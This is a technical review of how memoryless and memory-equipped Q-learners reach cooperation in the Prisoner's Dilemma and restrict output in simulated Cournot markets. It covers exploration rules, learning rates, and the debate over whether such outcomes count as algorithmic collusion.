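| (0, 2, 6, 10) | ε-greedy | Defection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 3, 6, 10) | ε-greedy | Defection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

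### With a learning rate of 1, the theorems hold up

At α = 1, the simulations differ from the theorems' assumptions only in that the game is finite and exploration fades instead of staying constant. The counts are close to the predictions in all eight rows. All 200 ε-greedy runs ended without mutual cooperation, and whether the softmax runs ended in mutual cooperation depended on the payoffs, as Theorem 1 predicts.

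One softmax run with the payoffs (0, 2, 9, 10) did not end in cooperation. Waltman and Kaymak attribute such small deviations to the finite number of rounds and the remaining exploration, and the size of the deviation fits this explanation. At the final temperature of 0.5, the long-run share of mutual cooperation for these payoffs is about 99.5%, so the chance of at least one exception in 50 runs is about one in five.

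The payoffs (0, 2, 6, 10) lie exactly on the boundary, because w − v and 2(v − u) are both 4. The predicted share of one third would give about 17 cooperating runs, but the simulations produced 10. If each run had a one-third chance of ending in cooperation, 10 or fewer would do so about 3% of the time. The observed share is therefore somewhat low, though still closer to a third than to none or all.

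These ten pairs had not settled permanently on cooperation. At T = 0.5, a pair with these payoffs leaves mutual defection about once in 3,100 rounds and mutual cooperation about once in 1,500. If Waltman and Kaymak had stopped the runs 10,000 rounds earlier, they would probably have found about as many cooperating pairs, but mostly different ones.

### Slower learning makes softmax cooperation harder

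In these runs with softmax exploration, lowering the learning rate sometimes turned cooperation into defection, but never the reverse. Cooperation broke down first for the payoffs with the smallest margin in the condition w − v > 2(v − u). The boundary case (0, 2, 6, 10) went from 9 cooperating runs to none between α = 0.50 and α = 0.20. The payoffs (0, 2, 9, 10), which satisfy the condition by 3, went from 50 cooperating runs to 1 between α = 0.20 and α = 0.05. The payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), which satisfy it by 6, still produced cooperation in 48 runs at α = 0.05.

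Waltman and Kaymak conclude that lower learning rates seem to require a stricter condition on the payoffs, but they do not derive it. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, found a closed-form relation between the learning rate and the payoffs that determines which outcome the players learn. Slow learners may need several joint mistakes, not just one, to start cooperating.

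The fall from 50 to 1 is far too large to be due to chance. It is less clear from the simulations alone whether the pairs at α = 0.05 would have kept defecting or just needed more time. Waltman and Kaymak report that even with the more favorable payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), softmax learners at this learning rate took a long time to start cooperating. This is the only one of the 32 settings for which they plot the number of cooperating pairs over time.

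### Slower learning makes ε-greedy cooperation possible

In the ε-greedy rows with the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), lowering α from 1 to 0.05 raised the number of cooperating runs from 0 to 48, which is the result that fits the theorems least. At α = 0.05, ε-greedy learners cooperated exactly as often as softmax learners.

With the payoffs (0, 2, 9, 10), the ranking of the two rules reversed at α = 0.05, where 13 ε-greedy runs ended in cooperation, compared with 1 softmax run. If the two rules were equally likely to produce cooperation, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand such comparisons. Over all four payoff sets, softmax learners cooperated in 109 of 200 runs at α = 1 and ε-greedy learners in none. At α = 0.05, softmax learners cooperated in 49 runs and ε-greedy learners in 61.

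These runs do not contradict Theorem 2, which applies only to α = 1. But they show that its conclusion, defection for all payoffs, does not hold in general for ε-greedy learners in experiments of this length.

The players kept exploring long enough to discover that defection pays. In the last 100,000 rounds, each ε-greedy player took its less preferred action about 580 times. At a learning rate of α = 1, a single defection against a cooperating player is enough to end cooperation. Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues (2017), in *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game*, derived the number of defections needed at lower learning rates, assuming that the other player keeps cooperating. For the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10) and α = 0.05, their formula gives 43.

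Since 580 is many times 43, the pairs cooperating in the last round had probably stopped and resumed more than once. They could resume because mutual defection quickly lowers both players' estimates for defection, while their estimates for cooperation remain high.

Waltman and Kaymak say that a lower learning rate α makes cooperation "somewhat more difficult" for softmax learners and "somewhat easier" for ε-greedy ones. Their counts change in those directions, but "somewhat" understates the changes, which are from 50 to 1 for softmax learners and from 0 to 48 for ε-greedy ones.

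The ε-greedy half of this summary does not hold at all lower learning rates. Xu and Zhao simulated memoryless ε-greedy learners in a family of games in which defecting earns the same extra amount against a cooperator as against a defector. The payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10) belong to this family, after a rescaling that does not affect ε-greedy learners. Slower learning made cooperation harder. At α = 0.05, cooperation emerged if the extra amount was at most about a quarter of w − u, which is the ratio for (0, 2, 8, 10). At α = 0.005, it had to be at most about a ninth, the ratio for (0, 1, 9, 10).

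Xu and Zhao's learners also differed from those of 2006 in their discount factor (0.99), their constant ε (0.00001), and the length of play (a billion rounds or more). The comparison rules out the extrapolation that ε-greedy learners cooperate more the more slowly they learn, but because of these other differences, it does not show at which learning rate the 2006 trend would have reversed.

### How robust is "quite robust"?

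Waltman and Kaymak call their theoretical predictions "quite robust" for both exploration rules. The evidence is strongest for their central claim, that memoryless Q-learners can learn to cooperate even though mutual defection is the only equilibrium. With the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), at least 48 of 50 softmax pairs learned to cooperate at every learning rate tested. Cooperation requires neither α = 1 nor an infinitely long game.

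The condition on the payoffs is less accurate. It still separates cooperation from defection at α = 0.50, but with slow learning (α = 0.05) it wrongly predicts cooperation for (0, 2, 9, 10) in 49 of 50 runs.

Waltman and Kaymak correctly point out that cooperation did not emerge between ε-greedy learners for most learning rates and payoffs, but this depends on which payoffs they chose. Half of the ε-greedy settings use (0, 2, 6, 10) or (0, 3, 6, 10), for which Theorem 1 does not predict convergence to cooperation even for softmax learners. These settings therefore provide little evidence about whether the exploration rule matters. The other two payoff sets are informative because the theorems predict opposite outcomes for them under the two rules. For these, with α below 1, ε-greedy pairs cooperated in 94 of 300 runs and softmax pairs in 248. Softmax pairs thus cooperated more on average,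 as predicted, but the difference comes entirely from the learning rates of 0.20 and 0.50.

In their discussion, Waltman and Kaymak stress that the exploration rule, the learning rate and the payoffs strongly influence the outcome, and they warn that studies that ignore such factors may not be very robust. Their tables support this warning better than they support the claim that α = 1 is a harmless simplification.

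### One schedule and one recorded round

Each exploration rule had only one schedule, so the simulations cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effect of how fast exploration faded. In the last round, a softmax player whose Q-values for the two actions differed by 8 also explored about 30,000 times less often than an ε-greedy player. A lower final ε could have changed the ε-greedy counts. When Xu and Zhao lowered a constant ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 at α = 0.05, cooperation became rarer in games where defecting was moderately profitable.

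The fading temperature also makes it harder to tell whether slow softmax learners needed more time. Suppose both players defect and have a Q-gap of 2. At T = 1, they both cooperate by mistake in the same round about once in 70 rounds, and at T = 0.5 about once in 3,100. The temperature fell from 1 to 0.5 over the last 116,000 rounds. Continuing the runs on the same schedule would have made these joint mistakes even rarer, so testing whether the learners needed more time would have required a slower schedule as well as a longer game.

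Finally, a count in round 500,000 shows how many pairs were cooperating then, but not how long they had cooperated or would continue to. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) ran memoryless softmax learners with the payoffs (0, 1, 3, 5), a learning rate of 0.01 and a constant temperature of 1. In one run, the players appeared to have settled on mutual cooperation, but they abandoned it after about two million rounds. A count in round 500,000 would have included this pair among the cooperators.

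That run used a discount factor of 0.8. With a discount factor of 0, the value Waltman and Kaymak used, Goll and colleagues found that the learners ended up mostly defecting, without a long cooperative phase first. So their example doesn't imply that the cooperating pairs of 2006 would have stopped cooperating, especially since those pairs had different payoffs and a falling temperature. But it shows that half a million rounds can be too few to distinguish lasting cooperation from a long temporary phase. In their simulations, Xu and Zhao used a more informative measure, the share of the last fifth of rounds in which a player preferred to cooperate.

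## Quantity-setting firms: the 2008 Cournot study and whether its outcome is collusion

Waltman and Kaymak began simulating competing firms in 2004 and wrote the 2006 theorems to explain the results. By the time the theorems were published, they had submitted a longer paper on the simulations to a journal. It appeared in 2008, and Waltman's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, reprints it.

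### Three levels of output

Firms in a Cournot market sell identical products, and their total output determines the price. In the 2008 simulations, the price was 40 minus total output (never below zero), and each unit cost 4 to produce. Two firms that make 12 units each therefore sell at a price of 16, and each earns 12 × (16 − 4) = 144.

Three benchmarks help to judge what such firms do. With two firms, they are:

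| | Output per firm | Total output | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest joint profit | 9 | 18 | 22 | 162 |
| Nash equilibrium | 12 | 24 | 16 | 144 |
| Competitive outcome | 18 | 36 | 4 | 0 |

If one firm produces 12 units, the other earns q × (24 − q) from producing q units, which is highest when q is also 12. The Nash equilibrium is therefore for each firm to produce 12. The firms would earn more by producing 9 each, but either could then raise its profit from 162 to 180 by producing 12. In the competitive outcome, firms ignore their influence on the price and increase production until the price equals the cost of a unit.

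### How far output fell

Waltman and Kaymak simulated markets with two to six firms, each of which could produce any whole number of units from 0 to 40. The firms used softmax exploration for a million rounds at temperature T = 1000 · 0.99999^t, which fell from 1,000 to about 0.05. All Q-values started at zero.

In one set of simulations, the firms had no memory. In another, they remembered their own output and their rivals' total output from the previous round. Some of the firms with memory were myopic, with a discount factor γ of 0, and others were far-sighted, with a γ of 0.9. The table shows average total output in the last 100 rounds, across 100 runs of each setting:

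| Firms | Nash | No memory, α = 0.05 | No memory, α = 0.50 | No memory, α = 1.00 | Memory, myopic, α = 0.50 | Memory, far-sighted, α = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0 | 22.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 25.1 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 26.3 | 22.1 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 27.6 | 22.2 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| 6 | 30.9 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 23.1 | 24.7 | 21.9 |

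Joint profit is highest at a total output of 18, regardless of the number of firms. At learning rates (α) of 0.50 and 1.00, the total output of memoryless firms was 53% to 65% of the way from the Nash level to 18. At α = 0.05, it was only about a fifth of the way, though still clearly below the Nash level. Two memoryless firms with α = 0.50 earned 314.7 together, compared with 288 in the Nash equilibrium and a maximum of 324.

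Memory made surprisingly little difference, but firms with memory may not have had time to learn to use it. In a duopoly, such a firm has 41 × 41 possible memories and 41 quantities to choose from, so it has 68,921 Q-values to learn. Over a million rounds, it updates each one fewer than 15 times on average.

### Why the firms held back

To explain these results, Waltman and Kaymak reduced the market to two memoryless firms and two quantities: the Nash quantity of 12 and some lower quantity. If the lower quantity is 10, one firm's profits are:

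| | The other produces 10 | The other produces 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **Produce 10** | w = 160 | u = 140 |
| **Produce 12** | z = 168 | v = 144 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which producing 10 is cooperation. It also satisfies the condition of the 2006 theorem for softmax learners, because w − v = 16 is greater than 2(v − u) = 8.

The same is true if the lower quantity is anywhere between 9 and 12. If it is 12 − d, a firm that cuts its output alone loses d², while two firms that cut together each gain 12d − 2d². The condition w − v > 2(v − u) then becomes d < 3, and at a quantity of exactly 9 its two sides are equal. A small cut from the Nash quantity costs a firm very little if its rival doesn't follow, and gains it much more if the rival does. This may help to explain why the simulated duopolies usually stopped short of the highest joint profit, although those firms had 41 quantities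 to choose from and the theorem allows only two.

The 2008 paper also proves a version of the theorem for learning rates below 1. In this two-quantity market, if α is greater than (v − u)/(w − u), the share of time in which both firms produce the lower quantity approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. Above this threshold, a single joint attempt can start cooperation. The threshold is 0.2 for quantities of 10 and 12.

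Waltman and Kaymak describe two opposing forces behind the result. Each firm's attempts to improve its own profit push the market toward the Nash equilibrium, but occasionally both firms cut output in the same round by chance and find that their profits rise. As in the 2006 theorem, the second force is usually stronger because the mistakes that start cooperation appear to sacrifice less payoff than the one that ends it. When the probability of exploration was fixed, the simulated firms typically spent most of their time in the Nash equilibrium.

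Waltman and Kaymak suggest, without a formal proof, that this reasoning holds for any number of firms. In their linear market, the comparison gives the same result. Moving from the Nash equilibrium to a joint cut requires all n firms to experiment at once, but their estimated losses add up to less than the loss one firm expects from abandoning the joint cut, provided output stays above the level that maximizes joint profit. With three or more firms, a full proof would also have to cover cases where some firms restrict output and others do not.

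Waltman and Kaymak point out that few other learning models predict collusion without punishment or communication. One exception is a trial-and-error model by Huck, Normann and Oechssler, in which a firm keeps changing its output in the same direction until its profit falls, and then reverses. Waltman and Kaymak also compared their Q-learning firms with people in laboratory experiments. Two people playing a Cournot game often collude, as two Q-learners do. Larger groups of people usually end up close to the Nash equilibrium, whereas six Q-learners still restrict output substantially.

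### Collusive outcomes and collusive strategies

The 2008 paper defines collusion as any outcome in which the firms' joint profit is higher than in the Nash equilibrium. Xu and Zhao also apply the word "collusion" to learners without memory. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, reject this usage. For economists, they argue, high prices amount to collusion only if the firms give each other a reason not to cut prices, by rewarding high prices and punishing cuts. They object that earlier studies of learning algorithms, such as the 2008 study, looked at outcomes rather than strategies. The firms in that study had no memory and could not punish each other, so their low output may only mean that they had failed to learn the best strategy.

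Calvano and colleagues add that output fell further in the myopic and memoryless cases than among far-sighted firms with memory. This is true of memoryless firms in markets with four or five firms, but the lowest duopoly output, 19.6, came from far-sighted firms with memory. But Calvano and colleagues' main objection doesn't depend on this comparison.

Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment directly in their own study. Two Q-learning firms chose among 15 prices, remembered both prices from the previous round, and used ε-greedy exploration that faded over time. Across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, they earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit available from full collusion. The researchers then forced one firm to cut its price for one round. The rival cut its price in response, and in most cases both prices returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. The forced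 cut lowered the first firm's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases. Without memory, the same algorithms set nearly competitive prices.

Memoryless softmax firms would fail this test. Suppose two of them each produce 10 units when learning stops. If one firm switches to 12, its rival keeps producing 10 because it has no memory, and the first firm earns 168 in every round instead of 160. These firms therefore reach a collusive outcome without using collusive strategies.

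If learning continues, the same deviation eventually lowers the first firm's profit. With α = 0.5, the rival's Q-value for producing 10 falls from 160 to 150, then to 145 and 142.5. After three rounds, it is below the Q-value of 144 for producing 12, so the rival switches too. The first firm has earned 168 three times and now earns 144, less than the 160 it gave up. The rival is only reacting to its own lower profits, although its switch looks like punishment. The threat of that switch doesn't keep the first firm from deviating, because the firm's Q-values don't represent the rival's response. The firm produces 10 because it has a low, outdated estimate of what producing 12 would earn.

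Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon abandon an algorithm that clearly fails to optimize, so it is unlikely to become a concern for antitrust authorities. But in this example, a firm that replaced its memoryless learner with a program that always produced 12 would soon earn less than before. It would have little financial reason to switch, at least as long as its rival kept learning in the same way. Whether real firms face this choice is uncertain, since *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing.

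Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, later called collusion genuine if the threat of retaliation sustains high prices, and spurious if the algorithms simply miss an opportunity to earn more. They classify the 2008 result as spurious and suggest that the temperature fell too fast for the firms to learn properly.

The label fits, but the explanation is doubtful. The temperature stayed above 100 for the first 230,000 rounds, which gave each firm in a duopoly time to try every quantity many hundreds of times. In the two-quantity market, the theorem also predicts low output even if the firms play forever at a constant low temperature, as long as α is above the threshold, so slower cooling would not remove the collusive outcome there.

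The 2023 paper's simulations of memoryless firms compared ε-greedy exploration with optimistic initialization, in which the Q-values start so high that a firm tries every action until the estimates come down. Only optimistic initialization led to high prices. Calvano and colleagues conclude that it seems to explain high prices among memoryless or myopic algorithms, but the 2006 theorem shows that softmax exploration can have a similar effect from any starting values.

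According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin also attribute the seemingly collusive behavior of Q-learners to imperfect exploration rather than to sophistication. Their simulations used a Cournot market too, in which the firms operated electricity storage.

### Cournot firms with unequal costs

Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025), in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, returned to quantity competition using the methods of the 2020 pricing study. Two firms chose outputs from 0 to 45 in steps of three. They used ε-greedy exploration, a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95, and each simulation ran until their preferred actions had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

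With equal costs, total output is 48 in the Nash equilibrium and 36 when joint profit is highest. Firms that remembered the previous round produced about 40 in total and earned a joint profit of about 1,275, close to the maximum of 1,296 and well above the Nash profit of 1,152. Firms without memory came very close to the Nash equilibrium, unlike the memoryless firms in the 2008 study.

The exploration rule could account for this difference. If each firm in this market can choose only between the Nash quantity of 24 and the next lower quantity, 21, then u = 567, v = 576 and w = 630. With these profits and α = 1, the 2006 theorems predict cooperation under softmax exploration and defection under ε-greedy exploration. But the 2008 and 2025 simulations also differed in learning rates, available quantities and length, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the exploration rule.

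Martin and colleagues then lowered one firm's costs and raised the other's, while keeping the total Nash output at 48. Economists usually expect such differences to make collusion harder, because the firms must agree on how to divide the profit as well as how much to produce in total. The learners with memory still restricted output at every level of cost inequality. They divided the profit so that each firm earned about the same multiple of what it could earn if its rival flooded the market.

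In the most unequal case, total output was lower than a monopolist with the more efficient firm's costs would have chosen. The two firms together earned about 1,800, the same as in the Nash equilibrium, because the high-cost firm produced more than it would have in that equilibrium. They were not colluding by the 2008 definition, which is based on joint profit, although their customers paid more than the Nash price. A definition based on outcomes therefore has to specify which outcome it uses, such as joint profit or price.

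Martin and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the learners with memory had acquired collusive strategies. Learners without memory did not collude, and in more than 60% of simulations, neither firm could gain by deviating for a single round. Possnig's *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* provides theoretical support for this kind of collusion by showing that learners in a Cournot market who observe a common state can converge to a collusive equilibrium.

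### Do learners with memory really punish?

A test of one-round deviations can miss more profitable deviations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of firms in the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues and then stopped all learning. They reproduced the original pattern. After a forced price cut, the rival almost always cut its price too, and in 98% of pairs both firms later returned to their earlier behavior. The forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

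They then forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it had after a price cut. This alone does not rule out a punishment strategy, which may respond to any departure from the agreed price. They found stronger evidence by calculating the best possible plan of prices against each rival's fixed strategy. Following that plan would have raised a firm's profit by 17.5% on average, and at least one firm could have gained in all but one pair.

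This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 study, in which both firms were playing a best response in about half of the sessions. The gap may be partly because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after two million rounds, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited until behavior had stabilized.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched firms with partners from other training runs. On a scale from 0 for the Nash price to 1 for the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The firms had learned to coordinate with one particular partner and had not learned a general strategy for keeping a rival's price high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices last because the firms never try profitable deviations. If so, these learners with memory resemble the memoryless softmax learners in this respect.

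## Dolgopolov's extension to any learning rate

The 2006 theorems apply only to a learning rate of 1, and the 2008 version for Cournot firms only to learning rates above a threshold. Dolgopolov found a closed-form relation between the learning rate and the payoffs for a class of reinforcement learners that includes memoryless Q-learning. The relation describes the limit as the players stop experimenting after exploring enough. According to Xu and Zhao, this extends Waltman and Kaymak's analysis to arbitrary learning rates, and softmax learners can still end up cooperating.

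### Many resting points instead of two

There are only two absorbing states when α = 1. A lower α creates many more, because a Q-value can then also lie between two payoffs. Xu and Zhao prove that in an absorbing state both players take the same action, their Q-value for that action equals its current payoff, and their Q-value for the other action is lower.

With the payoffs (0, 2, 9, 10), two players who have settled on cooperation have a Q-value of 9 for cooperation and any value below 9 for defection. Similarly, two players who have settled on defection have a Q-value of 2 for defection and any value below 2 for cooperation. Without exploration, a cooperating pair that values defection at 2 and one that values it at 8.5 would both cooperate forever, but under softmax the second pair is much more likely to stop.

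Finding the stochastically stable state requires comparing all of these. The usual method draws a tree of moves that leads from every other absorbing state to the candidate, and adds up the resistances of the mistakes the moves require, where a less likely mistake has a higher resistance. The candidate whose tree has the lowest total is stable. Dolgopolov simplified the comparison by ranking the absorbing states. As Xu and Zhao describe it, a single defection by one player is always enough to bring the pair a step closer to mutual defection, and once both players prefer defection, no single mistake changes that. Dolgopolov's ranking uses the resistances of mistakes. Xu and Zhao had to rank states by their Q-values instead, because under ε-greedy exploration a mistake has the same resistance in every state.

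### How many joint trials start cooperation

Suppose that both players defect and have Q-values of 0 for cooperation and 2 for defection. A joint trial is a round in which both cooperate by mistake, so each earns 9. The table shows how joint trials raise the Q-value of cooperation:

| Joint trials so far | α = 0.50 | α = 0.20 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 1.80 | 0.45 |
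| 2 | | 3.24 | 0.88 |
| 3 | | | 1.28 |
| 4 | | | 1.67 |
| 5 | | | 2.04 |

Both players start to prefer cooperation when this value exceeds 2. That takes one joint trial at α = 0.50, two at 0.20 and five at 0.05. In general, n joint trials are enough if

w − (w − u)(1 − α)^n > v.

The trials do not have to come in consecutive rounds, because the Q-value of cooperation stays the same while both players defect. But if one player cooperates alone between two joint trials, that player earns 0 and its Q-value for cooperation falls again.

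### Why one lone defection need not end cooperation

Partial updates also protect cooperation. With the same payoffs and α = 0.20, a lone defection by Player 2 only raises Player 2's Q-value for defection from 2 to 3.6 and lowers Player 1's Q-value for cooperation from 9 to 7.2. Player 1's value recovers as the players continue to cooperate.

Cooperation can end in two ways if Player 2 keeps defecting by mistake. Player 2 may learn that defection earns more than 9, or Player 1 may become so disappointed with cooperation that its Q-value drops below 2. The second way is faster if the defections come in consecutive rounds:

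| Learning rate | Defections until Player 2 prefers to defect | Consecutive defections until Player 1 does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 41 | 30 |

The first column assumes that Player 1 continues to cooperate and that its Q-value recovers between defections.

Moriyama and colleagues tested this resilience in 2017 with ε-greedy learners, using α = 0.25, ε = 0.1 and the payoffs (0, 1, 4.1, 5). They calculated that a player abandons cooperation after defecting six times against a cooperator. Three times are enough if the other player then defects once while the first player cooperates. The first player's payoff of 0 lowers its Q-value for cooperation from 4.1 to 3.075, which is below its Q-value for defection, by then 3.31.

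In 100 runs of 1,000 rounds, spells in which both players preferred cooperation lasted 73 rounds on average. The 2017 calculation gave 86, and an earlier version, which assumed that any lone defection ends cooperation, gave only 9. The 2017 figure was slightly too high because the calculation assumed every spell began with the Q-value of defection at its minimum. In the simulations, players often returned to cooperation before this value reached its minimum, so fewer defections were needed to end the next spell.

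### Why slow softmax learners still tend to defect

When Waltman and Kaymak lowered α from 0.20 to 0.05 with these payoffs, the number of softmax pairs that ended up cooperating fell from 50 to 1. The drop is surprising because, at α = 0.05, starting cooperation takes five joint trials, while ending it can take dozens of lone defections. A rough calculation, independent of Dolgopolov's formula, helps to explain it. The calculation weights each mistake under softmax exploration by the Q-gap, the difference between the two actions' Q-values.

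When both players cooperate with Q-values of 9 for cooperation and 2 for defection, the first lone defection has a resistance of 7, the gap between the two values. At α = 0.05, it raises the defector's Q-value for defection to 2.4, so that player's next defection has a resistance of 6.6 and the one after that 6.2. Each lone defection therefore makes the next one more likely. Only mutual defection can lower this Q-value again, which rarely happens because both players must make a mistake at once. As the temperature approaches 0, the wait for the first defection becomes much longer than the wait for all the later ones together. The resistance to leaving cooperation is therefore still 7, even though leaving takes many defections.

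Progress toward cooperation is much easier to lose. The first joint trial costs 2 for each player, or 4 in total. At α = 0.05, each player then has a Q-gap of 1.55. Another joint trial would cost 3.1, but a lone cooperation, which pushes that player's Q-value back down, costs only 1.55. The probability that the joint trial comes first is roughly exp(−1.55/T), which adds 1.55 to the total cost of starting cooperation. The remaining trials add 1.12, 0.72 and 0.33 in the same way. The totals for the payoffs (0, 2, 9, 10) are:

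| Learning rate | Cost of leaving defection | Cost of leaving cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.20 | 4.2 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 7 |

At low temperatures, the state with the higher cost of leaving prevails, so the calculation predicts cooperation at the two higher learning rates and defection at 0.05. The two costs are equal at a learning rate of about 0.06. In the boundary case (0, 2, 6, 10), lowering α from 0.50 to 0.20 raises the cost of leaving defection from 4 to 4.8, while the cost of leaving cooperation stays at 4. This explains why the number of cooperating pairs fell from 9 to 0.

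If α is greater than (v − u)/(w − u), one joint trial is enough, and the comparison reduces to the 2006 condition, w − v > 2(v − u). Below that threshold, cooperation requires more favorable payoffs. As α approaches 0, the number of joint trials needed grows without limit, and so does the difficulty of leaving defection. For any given payoffs, sufficiently slow softmax learners should therefore defect at low temperatures.

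This calculation follows only the most direct route between the two outcomes and assumes a temperature close to 0. At higher temperatures, the differences between costs matter less, and a slow learner can have many chances to try cooperation before lone trials push cooperation's Q-value all the way down. The predicted defection at α = 0.05 rests on a difference of only 0.7, so it may show up clearly only at a very low temperature.

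Under ε-greedy exploration, cooperation still cannot start unless both players try it in the same round at least once, but it can end through separate defections, each by one player alone. Defection should therefore prevail at every learning rate as ε approaches 0, which agrees with a theorem by Xu and Zhao.

### Moriyama's payoff conditions

Koichi Moriyama approached the learning rate from a more practical direction, by asking when a single accidental round of mutual cooperation is enough to make a player prefer cooperation. Moriyama, Kurihara and Numao (2011), in *Evolving Subjective Utilities*, restate the original condition. If both players have defected for so long that their Q-values have settled, one joint trial is enough when

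αw + (1 − α)u ≥ v.

The left side is the Q-value of cooperation after the trial, and the right side is the Q-value of defection. This is the same threshold for α as in the 2008 Cournot study, except that it allows the two Q-values to be equal. The threshold also holds for discount factors above 0.

Moriyama and colleagues originally used the condition to design learners that cooperate. Such a learner adds a bonus to its payoff from mutual cooperation before updating its Q-value. With the payoffs (0, 1, 3, 5) and α = 0.25, the bonus must be at least 1, which raises the payoff used in the update from 3 to at least 4.

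The 2011 study used a genetic algorithm to find the bonus. Each of 100 ε-greedy learners had its own function for converting payoffs into the values it learned from, and those that earned higher real payoffs were more likely to pass their function on. Full cooperation would give an average payoff of 3. After 10,000 generations, the average was above 2.7 in 83 of 100 runs and about 1.4 in the other 17.

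In one run that Moriyama and colleagues describe in detail, the best learner at the end valued exploiting a cooperator slightly above mutual cooperation, although they had expected successful learners to do the opposite. It converted the payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5 into about −10, −7.8, 15.1 and 15.6. This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection is now only 9% of the way from the lowest payoff to mutual cooperation, compared with 33% in the original game. Evolution had therefore made cooperation easier to learn, because one joint trial suffices at any learning rate above 0.09, and these learners used 0.25.

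The original condition assumes that the Q-value of defection has fallen all the way to v. That may not be true if the player has recently exploited a cooperator and earned z. In 2014, Moriyama and colleagues therefore derived a condition for a player that exploits a cooperator once and then goes through l rounds of mutual defection before the joint trial. With a discount factor of 0, it is

αw + (1 − α)u ≥ v + α(1 − α)^l (z − v).

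The last term is what remains of the gain from exploitation, and it shrinks with every round of mutual defection. Without it, the condition is the same as before. In the worst case, the player has exploited a cooperator so often that its Q-value for defection has reached z, and the last term is (1 − α)^l (z − v).

The temptation payoff z, which does not appear in the 2006 condition, matters here because these learners explore often and may not have time to forget a large gain. In their 2014 experiment, Moriyama and colleagues used u = 0, v = 1, z = 100, α = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, and ran 1,000 games of 1,000 rounds for each value of w. The next table combines their results, which exclude the first 100 rounds of each game, with what the 2014 and 2017 formulas imply for these payoffs:

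| w | Rounds of mutual defection needed first, worst case | Lone defections needed to end cooperation | Share of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 8 | 3 | 10.5% |
| 90 | 6 | 8 | 67.6% |
| 99 | 5 | 16 | 73.4% |

All four games satisfy the original condition, so it cannot explain the differences between them. A higher w shortens the wait before a joint trial can succeed, but it has a larger effect on how many lone defections the resulting cooperation can survive. With w = 10, defecting once against a cooperator raises a player's Q-value for defection to 25.75, far above 10. With w = 99, the player would have to do this 16 times before it preferred defection.

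The conditions of Moriyama and colleagues show whether one accidental success is enough to change a player's preference, which is useful for games of ordinary length with frequent exploration. Dolgopolov's result instead describes where the players spend most of their time as exploration disappears. The ε-greedy learners in the 2014 experiment cooperated in most rounds at w = 90 and w = 99, although the long-run prediction for such learners is defection.

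### Players that learn or explore differently

According to Dolgopolov, the findings also apply to asymmetric learners with different experimentation rules. For α = 1, the comparison of probabilities behind the 2006 theorem gives some idea of the effect of these differences.

Suppose that both players use softmax exploration but one has a higher temperature. That player is the more likely one to end cooperation by defecting alone. Starting cooperation still requires a mistake by both, including the player with the lower temperature, who makes fewer of them. If c is the ratio of the higher temperature to the lower one, and both temperatures approach 0 at this fixed ratio, the condition for cooperation becomes

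w − v > (1 + c)(v − u).

When the two temperatures are equal, c is 1 and the condition is the same as the 2006 one. If one player's temperature is twice the other's, cooperation requires w − v to be more than three times v − u. With payoffs (0, 2, 9, 10), cooperation is possible only if the higher temperature is less than 2.5 times the lower.

When α = 1, a single ε-greedy player prevents lasting cooperation. In every round of mutual cooperation, it defects with probability ε/2, however large its Q-gap. Cooperation starts only if both players cooperate by mistake in the same round, and the ε-greedy player does so with probability ε/2. When T is low, cooperation is therefore much more likely to end in a given round than to start. With the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), T = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, an ε-greedy player and a softmax player would cooperate roughly a tenth of the time, compared with more than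 99.99% for two softmax players.

Suppose the players have unequal learning rates, α = 0.50 and α = 0.05, and both defect with the payoffs (0, 2, 9, 10). If both try cooperating in the same round, the fast learner's Q-value for cooperation rises to 4.5 and the slow learner's to only 0.45. The fast learner then cooperates by choice, but the slow one still defects. After two rounds with a payoff of 0, the fast learner's Q-value for cooperation has fallen to 1.125 and it defects again. In either of those two rounds, a mistake by the slow learner would have been enough for both to cooperate again. The fast learner thus makes a second round of mutual cooperation somewhat easier to reach, but the slow learner needs at least five such rounds before it prefers to cooperate.

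### A disputed claim about other games

Dolgopolov's paper also includes a more general statement about games that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating actions that are worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. Dolgopolov stated that in these games, learners that do not explore can end up only in absorbing states. Xu and Zhao identified an error in this statement, objecting that learners can also cycle among several actions forever.

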